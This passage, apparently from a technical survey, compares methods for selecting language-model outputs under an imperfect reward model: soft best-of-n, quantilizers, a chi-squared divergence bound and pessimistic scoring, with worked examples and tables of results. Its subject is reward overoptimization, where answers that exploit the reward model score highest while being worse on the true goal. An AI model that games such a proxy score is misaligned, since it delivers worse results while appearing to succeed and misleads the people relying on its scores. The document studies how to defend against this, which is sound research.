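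In their controlled test, they generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made proxy and true scores agree except at the top, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true one. Even when this reversal affected only the top 5% of answers, well-tuned soft selection gave a true score about 10% higher than best-of-n from roughly n = 50 onwards. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. With tuned soft selection, the score stayed at its peak at large n instead of declining. When a proxy was misleading from the start, the best setting was no selection.

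If raw scores have a long tail, the top score among many answers tends to be far above the next one, so e^(sU) gives the top answer nearly all the weight and soft selection becomes nearly the same as best-of-n. Converting scores to percentiles prevents this. With a large n, no answer can then become more than s/(1 − e^(−s)) times as likely as it was before selection, which is about s times when s is large.

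### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, proposed in 2016, sets such a limit directly. It ranks the possible outputs of a base distribution by proxy score and draws one at random from the top fraction q. In practice, a developer can generate many answers and pick one at random from the highest-scoring tenth.

A quantilizer applies the threshold rule to outputs, so the expected goal is π(t), where t is the bar that accepts a share q of the base distribution. It can therefore have every reversal that a threshold can, but it limits the harm, because no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution. If harm is never negative and the base distribution causes an average harm of h, the quantilizer causes an average harm of at most h/q.

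Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely, just as a quantilizer makes none more than 1/q times as likely, but under the same limit the quantilizer selects higher-scoring answers on average. With a limit of ten, drawing from the top tenth gives scores at the 95th percentile on average, while best-of-10 gives the 91st.

The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If 1% of ordinary outputs are dangerous, every output in the top 1% could be dangerous. The guarantee also weakens as q gets smaller, so a developer who needs outputs that the base model produces once in a million attempts gets almost no protection.

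### A limit based on chi-squared divergence

Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues showed in 2025 that a developer can bound the gap between proxy and goal if the two are correlated under the base distribution and the new distribution stays close to it in chi-squared divergence,

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ P(z)²/Q(z) − 1.

A version of the bound takes only a few lines. Scale U and V so that both have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base distribution Q, and let ρ be their correlation, which must be positive. The quantity U − ρV then has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ² under Q. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its mean under the new distribution P can be at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²). Rearranging gives

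**E_P[V] ≥ (E_P[U] − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)) / ρ.**

The developer can observe E_P[U], so she knows the goal has improved if the gain in score exceeds the square-root term. For a quantilizer, χ² = 1/q − 1. If scores are normal under Q, the bound guarantees an improvement for any q down to about 4% when ρ = 0.9, and down to about 0.2% when ρ = 0.99. The bound holds however the error depends on the goal, whereas the earlier guarantees required independent errors.

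A limit on chi-squared divergence also stops the model from raising its average score with almost no divergence, which is what makes a KL limit useless with long tails. In the earlier example, where P(U > t) was 1/t², the KL divergence needed to raise the average score by about 20 shrank towards zero as the model aimed for higher scores. The chi-squared divergence needed is about 100 whether the model aims for scores above 1,000 or above a million. If the tail is heavier, such as 1/t^1.5, the chi-squared divergence shrinks towards zero as well. The bound excludes such cases because it requires a finite variance.

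However, the penalty discourages rare good answers as much as rare exploits. To make the model always do something it now does once in 10,000 attempts, a developer would need a chi-squared divergence of nearly 10,000, at which the bound guarantees very little.

### Pessimistic scoring

A developer can lower the scores she has least reason to trust, instead of limiting how far selection can go. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts badly on unusual answers, so its squared error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. The method subtracts a multiple of that error from the reward and then applies best-of-n.

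They tested the method on answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to three sets of reasoning problems. The small network had been trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
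| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty greatly reduces the decline on GSM8K. But on the other two sets, choosing the most familiar-looking answer without the reward model works better than combining familiarity with the reward model. The reward model made results worse on those sets at large n, and the penalty only partly offset this. The choice of features also matters. On GSM8K, a network trained to predict the outputs of a random network instead reached at most 74.9% at n = 512.

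Yu and colleagues prove that the method beats best-of-n in a simplified setting with linear rewards, under assumptions they call somewhat strong. They contrast it with a 2025 method by Audrey Huang and colleagues, which applies pessimism to the whole distribution of selected answers, using rejection sampling to keep it close to the base model's. Yu and colleagues say the 2025 method has strong guarantees but is too conservative, because it penalises all unusual answers equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them.

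### Comparing the methods

In Gans's model with three possible answers, answer C is the worst and makes up 2% of the original output, but it has the highest score, 0.02 above the best answer, A.

| Method | Expected quality |
|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | 0.743 |
| Best-of-n, n = 4 (the best n) | 0.844 |
| Best-of-n, n = 100 | 0.466 |
| Soft best-of-n, n = 100, s = 29 | 0.86 |
| Quantilizer, top 51% (the best share) | 0.880 |
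| Quantilizer, top 2% | 0.400 |
| Best-of-n, n = 100, after a penalty of 0.05 on C | 0.900 |

The quantilizer does well because A happens to make up almost half of the original output, and it does as badly as possible with the wrong q. The penalty on C is the only method in the table that changes the ranking, so only it lets the developer use a large n safely. It works because C is rare, and a developer could plausibly notice that C is unfamiliar.

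How well a method works elsewhere depends on where the errors come from.

| Method | Long-tailed luck | Rare exploits | Bad outputs that are common and overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by m(u) | Avoids the loss if m(u) is known at the top | Same | Same |
| New independent measurement | Reduces it | Helps only if the exploit fails the second time | No help if the fault persists |
| Soft selection | Limits the loss, if scores are percentiles | Limits the loss | Limits it only by selecting less |
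| Quantilizer | Limits the loss | Limits the loss to 1/q times the base rate | Little protection |
| Chi-squared limit | Limits the loss if variance is finite | Limits the loss | Bounds it, if ρ is known |
| Pessimistic scoring | No help if lucky cases look ordinary | Can remove it | No help |

The last column is the hardest for methods that rely on the base distribution. In Wahi's example, the reward model overrates the most common output. Because that output is familiar, a penalty on unfamiliar answers would make it even more likely to be selected, and staying close to the original model would preserve it. The developer has to find out that the output is bad, and because it is common, judging even a small random sample of outputs would reveal this.
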